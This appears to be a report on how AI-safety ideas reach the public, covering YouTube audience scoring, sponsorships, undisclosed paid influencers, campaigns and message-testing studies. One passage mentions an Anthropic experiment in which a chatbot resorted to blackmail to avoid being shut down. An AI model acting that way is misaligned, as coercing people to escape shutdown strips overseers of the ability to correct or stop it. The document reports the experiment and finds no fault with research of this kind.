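The score counts 84,500 views from people like Miles's audience as much as 507,000 from people like those on TikTok. A creator who wanted a good score would do better to make videos for computer science students than for their parents. Whether that is right depends on the video's purpose. One gifted student may well be worth more than six other viewers if the aim is to recruit researchers, but her vote counts the same as each of her parents' if the aim is to elect politicians who will regulate AI.

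Abramovitch wrote that the score should favour people who could go into technical work on AI safety, and that he cared more about attracting a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. *Subscriber count graphs of popular YouTubers on ASI risk* (2026) similarly argues that the views of "powerful or technical people" are worth more to a movement to pause AI. Powerful people can change policy, but it's less clear why a technical person would matter more than anyone else to a politician counting votes.

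The evidence for the 12 is weak. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco venue called Mox or a social event called Taco Tuesday, which AI-safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch accepted that the sample was biased towards San Francisco and AI safety, but he still thought 12 was probably too low.

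Trazzi replied that people would naturally name Miles, who for years was almost the only person presenting videos on the subject. He also suspected a circular argument, in which Miles has a good audience because the right people watch him. The survey shows that Miles influenced some people now in the field, but it can't show whom a channel those people don't watch would influence.

Abramovitch and Chen also considered scoring audiences roughly by income, with the world average of about $12,000 a year scoring 1 and the average American scoring 7. But in their Super Bowl comparison, they gave a mostly American audience a 3. Trazzi reported that a third of his TikTok viewers were American and more than half lived in rich countries. By income, his American viewers alone would bring his score to 2.3 even if everyone else scored 0, but he received a 2.

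Chen said he was more confident in the ranking than in the value of a single adjusted minute. He thought the average person in the world might be too low a baseline, and suggested the average American instead. That would change every score by the same factor and keep the ranking the same, but changing the scores of particular audiences could alter it. Miles's audience score gives him three times as much credit per view as Rational Animations, so his adjusted total would fall by two-thirds if both audiences scored 4.

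### Minutes watched and actions taken

Dickens raised a different objection, that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million people watch an hour. The longer video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million viewer-minutes to the introduction's 200 million.

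Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but he was fairly confident that he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewers over the 100 million. His answer shows how far he departs from his own formula. Suppose the value of a view grows with the minutes watched, *m*, as *mᵃ*. If he is indifferent between the two videos when *N* million people watch the long one, then:

$$100 \times 2^a = N \times 60^a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\ln(100/N)}{\ln 30}$$

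For *N* between 4 and 6, *a* is between 0.95 and 0.83. An *a* of 1 would count all minutes equally, so Abramovitch's weighting is close to that. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes instead. In the commenter's example, the two-minute video would then score higher by about four to one. Nobody in the discussion had data to show which curve is more accurate.

Spartz earned about $7 from advertisers per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money per view. He still defends long videos because he thinks short ones rarely persuade viewers to buy a product, let alone join a protest.

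Trazzi's main criticism is that Abramovitch measured viewing, although he wanted viewers to act. Trazzi quotes Abramovitch as saying that funders are trying to buy engagement, career changes, protests or letters to the government. In May 2025, Siliconversations, a channel that was not on the list, released a video that did little except urge people to email their representatives. Its roughly 80,000 views led to at least 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with Control AI, the campaign group that built the email tool, had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to.

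Trazzi proposes replacing minutes watched with the share of views that lead to the action a video asks for, and adding scores for originality and for filling a gap in the field. The first change would reward creators for asking viewers to do something easy. Siliconversations' video promised that sending an email would take 17 seconds, and a legislator may give little weight to a message that took so little effort. The channel's viewers may also have already agreed with it. Trazzi says his measure could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

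Abramovitch defended viewer-minutes as an imperfect stand-in for engagement, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video shorter than a minute. Both he and Trazzi are partly right. A measure based on actions will tend to favour those that can be counted within days, such as emails, over those that can't, such as career changes. Viewer-minutes avoid this bias, but only because they don't measure action.

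### What AI in Context found out

In December 2025, the team behind AI in Context reviewed its first two videos. It had hoped the first would get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

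Nearly all the traffic to both videos came from within YouTube, with only 4% of the first video's traffic and 1.1% of the second's coming from elsewhere. 80,000 Hours had promoted the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. The share of people who clicked on the video when they saw it rose over time, and the team concluded that the people it reached through YouTube liked it more than the early audience did, many of whom had come from the newsletter. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, urged his followers to watch the second video twice, but the team saw no clear effect on its views.

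This suggests that AI in Context reached beyond the people who already followed 80,000 Hours, but it doesn't show how far. YouTube recommends videos to people who have watched similar ones, so a video about superintelligence may mostly reach people who like videos about technology.

The team said in its review that it lacked good data on who was watching and on whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour, and it called impact its biggest open question. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do.

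Without that information, the team could only guess the value of an hour of viewing. It thought an hour might be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Readers of the site are more often the people the team wants to reach and probably pay closer attention, although viewers are less likely to have found the material without the video. At the low end of that range, the equivalent of one reading hour would cost $33 for the first video and $117 for the second, which the team said was still fairly cheap compared with its other programmes. But a hundredfold range is too wide for comparing one video with another.

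For its third video, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 80,000 Hours tried to make the next steps clearer by building a web page that directs people according to whether they need more background, new skills or a list of opportunities. One commenter wanted the page to include options besides working in AI safety, such as donating. Another asked who the intended audience was, whether anyone had tested the script on that audience, and whether the video was too technical for the general public. Earlier, in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, Messinger had said that the team was still finding out whether it could make good videos and would think more about the target audience later.

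### What is known about the viewers

OutlierKit's account of Rational Animations is probably the most detailed public description of any of these audiences. According to OutlierKit, 85% of the channel's viewers are male, 75% are aged 18 to 34, and 59% live in the United States. OutlierKit also describes the viewers as highly educated and active in the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

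OutlierKit inferred these figures from public data, such as the videos' titles and descriptions and the other channels that viewers watch, rather than measuring them. They may still be roughly right, but a model given videos based on rationalist essays will predict an audience of rationalists, whoever is watching. The results also look too tidy. The shares for five rich countries add up to 101%, which leaves no share for viewers in India or Brazil, and the age groups include nobody under 18 or over 54.

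The channels themselves have much better information. According to Google's *Understand your YouTube audience*, creators can see how many different people watched in the past 28 days and their demographics, although data on location and gender may be limited. The reports also separate new viewers from returning ones, according to another Google help page. Only someone signed in to the channel's account can see this data.

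Some creators do publish demographic data about their viewers. Trazzi reported that 88% of his TikTok viewers were over 25 and 61% over 35, older than Abramovitch had assumed when he scored the audience. A media kit for *MinuteEarth*, a general science channel, lists 78% of the audience as male and 62% as aged 18 to 34. The kit is undated and does not come from YouTube. If its figures are accurate, an AI-safety channel could have a young, male audience simply because science videos on YouTube tend to attract one.

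| Viewers' characteristics | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Trazzi's figures for TikTok, OutlierKit's estimate for Rational Animations | YouTube's own figures for the main channels |
| Gender | OutlierKit's estimate for Rational Animations | Measured figures for any of the channels |
| Country | Trazzi's partial figures for TikTok, OutlierKit's estimate for Rational Animations | Audience by country for the main channels |
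| Education | OutlierKit's general description | Any measurement, which would need a survey |
| Earlier views on AI | Nothing | Whether viewers were already worried |
| What viewers did next | Siliconversations' emails, a few stories about careers | Clicks, sign-ups and later actions |

Creators could fill in most of the first three rows in an afternoon by publishing screenshots from their accounts. The last three would take more work. A channel could survey a random sample of its viewers, although the most enthusiastic would probably be the most likely to answer. 80,000 Hours could report how many visits and sign-ups each video produced.

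An economics student asked for $14,800 on Manifund to check the quality-adjusted viewer-minute against real viewers. The student would invite ten people to each of eight watch parties at the University of California, Berkeley, and test whether measures such as click-through rates and repeat views correlate with curiosity and later learning. Trained raters would also score about 50 videos and their comments. The student had raised nothing for the project in the previous year. The test would involve about 80 people around a leading university, who are probably much more like Miles's audience than like the general public.

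## Routes to people who do not follow AI-safety channels

ControlAI, the British campaign group whose tool lets people email their representatives about AI, has drawn far more views through other people's channels than through its own. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid for on another channel in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from April 2026 published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives these figures.

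### Borrowed audiences

In a sponsorship, a group pays a creator to cover its subject for viewers who came for something else. AI-safety groups mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI. They have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who shares tips on TikTok about using AI. These creators' viewers may be new to AI safety, but they aren't a cross-section of the public. Science channels may attract mostly young men, judging by MinuteEarth's media kit, and people who want tips on AI probably use it already.

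As a rule of thumb, Spartz, who runs Species, expects a sponsor to pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views, with wide error bars. At that rate, the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views would cost $54,000 to $126,000, or 14 to 33 views per dollar. AI in Context got about 36 views per dollar with its first video, so sponsored views are probably no cheaper than views on one's own successful channel. They are more predictable, because a sponsor can look up how many views a channel usually gets. Spartz's rule is for ordinary sponsorships, where the sponsor often gets only a minute or so of the video. A whole episode on the sponsor's subject may cost more.

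AI companies are paying the same creators. Aftermath, citing a news report with an unnamed source, says that Microsoft and Google have paid creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships of several months. The business influencer Megan Lieu, whose largest AI deal was with Anthropic, says her biggest contracts are worth around $30,000. A non-profit could afford creators at her level but would struggle to outbid Microsoft for the most popular ones.

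People reached through another creator's channel may do little after watching. According to Trazzi, ControlAI's video with Rational Animations led to far fewer emails than a Siliconversations video with a much smaller audience. The Rational Animations video may be the ControlAI video that has 1.6 million views. The difference in emails may be due to how directly viewers were asked to send them, rather than to who was watching.

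### Scripts, payment and disclosure

Sponsors ask for very different amounts of control. In September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, described an offer from a lobbying firm that would not name its client. The firm had already written a script for her warning that AI will destroy humanity, and it specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, treats the offer as proof that people manufacture fear of AI for money, but concedes that the offer left no financial trail. Without one, nobody can tell whether the client was an AI-safety group.

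Green's case looks different. He told the Post that he takes several points of view on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. His guests there included critics of AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His sponsor presumably did not want a presenter who would just repeat its opinions, since it chose one who did not share them.

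Some critics object to the argument's origins, whether or not the presenter believes it. An essay on fromjason.xyz lists Anthropic, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning non-profit, among the sources in one of Green's videos. The essayist calls extinction warnings a strategy for regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that suit them and shut out competitors, and argues that strict rules would eliminate freely available AI models and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

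Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. ControlAI campaigns for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which suggests it isn't trying to help the companies that build them. Still, a rule that burdens Anthropic could burden a smaller competitor more, so the essayist's worry doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

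The US Federal Trade Commission expects influencers and advertisers to disclose paid content clearly, and TikTok's policy does not allow companies or campaigns to pay creators for political content, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter's feed*. But two motherhood influencers who praised American AI marked their posts as advertisements without naming the advertiser, WIRED found in a report reproduced by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). The advertiser was Build American AI, which opposes tight regulation. Its briefing document described extending the campaign beyond "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators.

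Other creators appear to disclose nothing. For Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell traced shortened links on X through a shared tracking address to Urban Legend, a firm that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. He found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken part in at least two dozen AI campaigns, mostly without saying so. Only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of AI, and most of the others favoured the industry or opposed regulation. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Model Republic, is critical of AI companies, but the links are public, so others can check them.

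None of this excuses the AI-safety side, because a viewer who hears a scripted opinion without knowing who paid for it has been misled, whichever side paid. A sponsor could address most of the complaint by naming itself in the video and publishing what it asked the creator to say, but that might make the sponsorship less effective. *How to Engage with New Media* (DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell, 2026), a guide for non-profits, explains that audiences trust creators because they seem to speak from experience and not for an institution. A creator who names a campaign group as the sponsor loses some of that trust.

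### Short clips

Platforms now choose most of what people see, so even an unknown account's first short clip can reach many strangers without a sponsor if the platform's software predicts that people will watch it. In 2025, people spent only 7% of their time on Instagram on posts by friends, according to a Meta court filing that DiResta and colleagues cite.

In the forum post *Can TikToks communicate AI policy and risk?*, Caitlin, a newcomer with a six-month grant to move into AI policy, announced a TikTok and Instagram channel called AICuriousGirl. She planned one- to two-minute videos on subjects from job losses to misaligned AI, and asked experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes a week checking drafts. She planned to post as much as she could and learn from the results, even if the videos were unpolished. Robert Miles takes almost the opposite approach, releasing a video only if it is the best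 on its topic in some respect.

Spartz doubts that short clips lead viewers to do anything. As evidence, he says advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a short view than for a long one, presumably because it sells less. Trazzi's TikTok clips got 217 views per dollar in Dickens's table, about six times as many as AI in Context. Discounted at Spartz's ratios, those 217 views equal about 2 to 22 long views, fewer than AI in Context got per dollar.

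But an advertiser pays for sales, and a clip that introduces someone to an idea may be useful even if it sells nothing. One participant in the same discussion thought short videos were relatively good at introducing a topic but relatively bad at getting people to act. That would make them useful only if some viewers went on to longer material. A creator could check this by counting how many viewers follow a link from a clip to a full video, although the count would miss anyone who found the full video weeks later. DiResta and colleagues expect even a viral post to bring "only a moment of visibility and attention, not lasting influence".

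Clips about extinction also compete with many other videos about AI. *Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 study from Free Systems, covers about 25,000 videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, with more than two billion views in total. Researchers found the videos by searching for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI, and transcribed them by machine. The AI models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 sorted the videos in several passes, first by relevance and attitude and later by topic. The researchers checked samples by hand to set the thresholds. Videos that embrace AI outnumbered those that resist it by about three to one. The table shows the largest topics on each side, weighted by views.

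| Videos that embrace AI | Share | Videos that resist AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

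If views split between the two sides in the same ratio as videos, videos about existential risk get about 2% of all views (8% of a quarter). Many of the most popular of these videos show Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, or other well-known figures warning about it, so the arguments still come largely from people already prominent in the debate. Others are more unusual, such as a TikTok video that calls AI demonic.

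Two readers criticised the study in its comments. One pointed out that the researchers had classified what creators said, not how viewers reacted, so a video with two million views counts as favourable even if its comments are full of complaints about AI "slop". The other doubted that memes such as an AI-made panda dance express any opinion about AI. Without them, the ratio would fall from three to one to roughly 1.7 to one. The keywords may also have influenced the ratio, since a different list would have found different videos. The small share for existential risk is less sensitive to these problems, because reclassifying memes would not add any videos about extinction.

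Spartz has found that a more alarming title can help a video compete. His video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and he says the video went on to reach 10 million views. People who watch it may still get an accurate idea of the experiment, but those who only see the title won't.

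### Training new creators

Two fellowships have tried to increase the number of people making such videos. Mox, the San Francisco venue where Abramovitch asked people about their favourite YouTubers, planned to pay 20 newcomers to work full-time on videos and podcasts for three months. In its pitch, Mox promised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar spent.

That rate comes from existing creators, so it mostly excludes those who failed early. If a fellow costs $30,000 in pay and staff time, she would need 3.6 million viewer-minutes to match the promised rate. That is about 900,000 views of a 12-minute video if people watch a third of it. Few beginners manage that in three months, although someone who continues for years could eventually pass it.

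The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley recruited experienced creators who had made videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips. For eight weeks, at least 60% of what they posted had to be about AI's effects on society, a topic that included automation at work as well as catastrophe. About a dozen fellows took part, seven of them women. The fellowship works partly like a sponsorship, because the fellows already have audiences. Its effect could last longer than that of a single sponsored video, but only if the fellows keep covering AI after the requirement ends.

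This approach could add audiences like that of Janet Oganah, one of the fellows. She was born in Kenya, lived mostly in London and posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly about AI and work. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room," she told the Post. She says about 70% of her audience are women, and that her viewers include members of the African diaspora and people in the United States, Britain and East Africa.

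Fellows also have to learn which terms to avoid. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told them that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He practised by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that they asked questions when he said "I think we might all die". Such questions are better evidence of interest than a view count, but they don't show that the person agrees.

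The Future of Life Institute supports creators more directly. By April 2026, its digital media accelerator had funded 30 projects in about a year. According to its application form, the accelerator planned to spend $100,000 a month. A year at that rate would cost about as much as the institute's advertisements in North Carolina.

### Podcasts, television, books and films

Podcast guests can reach a large general audience without paying for it. Steven Bartlett and Ezra Klein, who host popular interview podcasts on business and politics, both cover AI safety regularly. According to Pew figures that DiResta and colleagues cite, just over half of American adults listened to or watched a podcast in the past year, and a third get news from podcasts at least sometimes. The host decides whom to invite and what to ask, so a campaigner can't count on an invitation or control what listeners hear.

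News coverage can reach people even faster. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, his posts on X drew more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Even a tenth of that would be more views than any AI-safety video has received. Coxon also gave interviews, including one to Bret Baier on Fox News, whose viewers are mostly conservative and older than the typical audience of an AI YouTube channel.

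Coxon soon faced much the same suspicion as sponsored creators. When Baier asked whether third parties had worked with him on the campaign, Coxon answered, "Not at all". The technology publication Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had helped to arrange his media appearances, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview for the day after he resigned. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to the publication. If the firm did help him, his warning would be no less accurate, but he could lose the trust that Fox News viewers had just given him because his answer to Baier was misleading.

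The warning also gave its new audience little to do. In Fortune (2026), the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without offering evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that Coxon had revealed no private information about the companies' practices. Fortune's writer asked what she should tell a friend who covers the arts, and found that Coxon's main call to action was for other AI researchers.

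Much of a book's influence may come through people who discuss it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has already led to a video by AI in Context and a guest appearance with Green. Many people who heard its argument this way will never read the book, so even exact sales figures would understate its reach. Those figures would also include copies bought by people who already agreed with the title.

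In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, but that is weak evidence that the book caused the attack. Industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". Campaigners who tell millions of strangers that a few companies may kill their children should expect some of their audience to be unstable, and can at least make clear that violence is wrong and would not help.

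The most prominent recent example in film is *The AI Doc* (2026), a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. Its trailer, which features Ladish prominently, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. Studios often pay to promote trailers, so this count doesn't measure how many people saw the film, but it does show that several million people at least started the trailer.

### Advertising

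Advertising can reach people who would never choose to watch a video about AI, and advertisers can choose where their ads run. On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a campaign that "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that the campaign spent $1.2 million in North Carolina on television, streaming and online advertisements.

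Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar of advertising buys about 8 minutes of viewing. At that price, the $8 million would buy 64 million showings of a one-minute advertisement. The five states have about 30 million people, so the average resident would see it about twice. For North Carolina alone, the average is a little under one showing per resident. AI in Context's first video produced more minutes of viewing, about 84 million, for a fiftieth of the cost, but its viewers chose to watch it and could live anywhere.

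The advertisements hardly mention extinction. In one, a narrator asks whether children will still have the "friends and mentors, teachers and coaches, and first dates that shaped us" (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). Another praises the hands that built America, because "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work". The launch announcement quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Someone could be moved by all this and support tighter rules for chatbots without ever having considered superintelligence.

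The institute has reasons for this choice. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. ABC's October poll, which used a different list, also ranked extinction last. An advertiser who wants support for regulation in general will naturally start with what people already care about, but will have to pay for a second message if the goal is also for people to understand extinction risk.

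Protect What's Human also recruits ordinary people to make videos. According to 虎嗅网, the campaign's recruitment page says it is looking for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. The article compares this with the Four Minute Men of the First World War, 75,000 American volunteers who read out speeches from a common government text. The comparison is fair if the campaign supplies the opinions, but paying a teacher to say what she already thinks about chatbots in her classroom is closer to paying for her time. Viewers can't tell which is happening unless the campaign publishes its instructions to the people making the videos.

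### Politicians, unions, churches and parents

People who distrust campaigners may listen to a politician they support or the leader of their union. To bring such figures together from both political sides, the Future of Life Institute invited church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and supporters of Trump to a meeting in New Orleans, according to The Verge Today. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose principles include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

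The Future of Life Institute then held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, which by its own count drew more than 650 leaders and advocates. The main speakers were Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump who remains influential on the American right. Sanders complained that the public "has had virtually no input into the AI revolution", as Common Dreams reported. Few people could make that complaint and be believed by both men's followers, but with both men on the programme, neither had to persuade the other's followers.

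A broad coalition tends to agree on general principles. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published with the declaration, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would dispute that principle. The second most popular, at 77%, was that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. The new allies don't necessarily share the fear of extinction that motivates AI-safety groups, and a union may leave the coalition once it has secured rules on automation.

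Unlike a YouTube channel, groups such as unions and churches have regular contact with members who did not come to hear about AI. A union can discuss AI at a branch meeting about a contract, and a pastor can bring it up with people who have known him for years. But signing a declaration takes a leader little effort, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many members have heard of the declaration. A union could find out by asking its members.

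Professional bodies could also reach people who do not follow AI-safety channels. In March 2026 the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had directed Florida's state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Counsellors who take the training will meet frightened parents who have not seen any AI-safety videos. The training will mainly cover chatbots that harm vulnerable users, though, and it is unknown whether learning about them makes anyone more concerned about superintelligence.

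In Britain, ControlAI has directly asked politicians to sign a statement that mentions extinction. More than 90 had signed by November 2025, including the left-wing MP John McDonnell, according to ControlAI (2025). They can raise the subject with constituents and the press, although most voters will never hear which statements their representative has signed.

Students are a newer target. Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026 by veterans of the climate movement, set out to organise walkouts at more than 100 American colleges that October. It wants to pause AI and put it under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group pays $2,000 a week, that its organisers also run a programme for online creators, and that its public pages don't name its donors. A sceptic quoted in the article calls the campaign astroturfing, meaning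 a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism, but a group that asks students to protest in public could reasonably be expected to tell them who pays its organisers.

Merve Hickok, who works on present-day harms and runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says that money flowing to both camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. If that phrase catches on among Republicans, an AI-safety group's name on a message could put off the conservatives the group hopes to reach through Bannon.

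### Audiences that are still hardly reached

Nearly all of these campaigns and creators work in English. More than 40 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home. Many of them also speak English, but the rest would have trouble following any of the videos described so far. Outside the country, people may hear about the campaigns only from their critics. 虎嗅网, for example, describes Protect What's Human as anxiety manufactured for profit, and a Chinese reader who learns of the campaign there may never have heard the argument it is meant to promote.

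AI-safety communicators also miss many older people, at least online. DiResta and colleagues report that 43% of American adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, compared with one in five adults overall. Since under-30s are about a fifth of adults, roughly one in seven older adults must get news there. Older people also watch television, where the Future of Life Institute has advertised and Coxon has appeared. Churches are promising too, because their congregations tend to be older than the population. Trazzi's figures suggest that TikTok may still be of some use, since most of his viewers were over 35, but his clips reach only a tiny share of people that age.

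People who avoid the news may be the largest group. Only 36% of Americans said in a 2025 Pew survey that they follow the news regularly, and just 16% had paid for news. A newspaper essay or an interview with a resigning researcher reaches people who don't follow the news regularly only if someone they follow mentions it. DiResta and colleagues recommend sorting audiences by the media they use rather than by age or race, which would lead a campaigner to fitness coaches, parenting accounts and outdoor channels. So far, AI-safety groups have mostly approached science educators and people who already talk about AI. Frame's recruit from the world of romance novels is one of the few exceptions.

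## What changes minds: experiments on messages and messengers

Message tests can show whether an advertisement or a video changes minds. They are most informative when they include a control group, whose members answer the same questions without seeing the message. If 50% of the control group and 55% of those who watched a video say they worry about extinction, the video's estimated effect is the difference, five percentage points.

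Chance alone can produce a gap between two groups. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered survey experiment, plans for 250 people in each main group, and a gap of up to about nine points between two groups of that size could be luck. Where people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the difference between the group averages by the spread of the answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{message}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

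Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In a very large sample, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, so the effect size matters too.

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer questions, see a message and answer again, with no control group. This design is cheaper, but people who have just read an article about AI killing everyone can guess the answer the researchers hope for and may give it. Most studies of extinction messages so far have this weakness.

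### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better placed to interpret human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

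For the main question, people estimated how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and said how confident they were. They also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

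Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89 people, about half the audience. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the global-priority statement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of only about two people, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

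People who knew less about the subject moved further. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

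Among the 15 people who had heard a little, nine changed their answer, all upwards. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512, so luck is a poor explanation. Politeness could explain it, because someone who has just spent an hour with Soares knows which answer he would like and may want to please him. The survey was anonymous, which makes this less likely, but Kestin and Soares accept that social pressure may have played a part.

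The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Unlike the audience, the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, but most of the gap probably arose because people already worried about AI were more likely to attend a talk on a book with that title. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unconvinced. Soares co-wrote the study and has an obvious interest in the result.

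Only two of the ten people who said they knew the field well changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that these experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. Before the event, people's estimates didn't depend on how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, newcomers gave higher estimates than the experts.

### Short texts and news items

*Effective AI Outreach*, by Noah Wilson, describes a pilot study of whether much less than an hour is enough to change minds. One hundred Americans each read a text about AI risk, chosen at random from four. Twenty were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at a total cost of $125.71. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81%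 said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

Wilson's design can't support his conclusion that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence, because he had no control group and didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand. He asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, and offered three answers for "more" and only one for "less". Most people who have just read a warning will probably say it had some effect.

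Wilson's random assignment does allow a fair comparison between the four texts. A story about humanity gradually losing control of AI scored highest, with an average change in concern of 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. A summary of experts' fears scored 1.52, an analogy about an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company scored 1.36, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals scored 1.24. With 25 readers per text, these differences could be chance (p = 0.18). The reported effect size, a Cohen's *f* of 0.228, measures how far the four texts differed from one another, so it doesn't support Wilson's claim that reading had a moderate impact. He would have needed a little over 200 people for a good chance of detecting a true difference that large.

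The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked people for their views before and after showing them a message. Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports the group's first test, in which 500 American and Dutch participants saw a news article or video, with 50 people in each of ten surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women changed their views more than men did.

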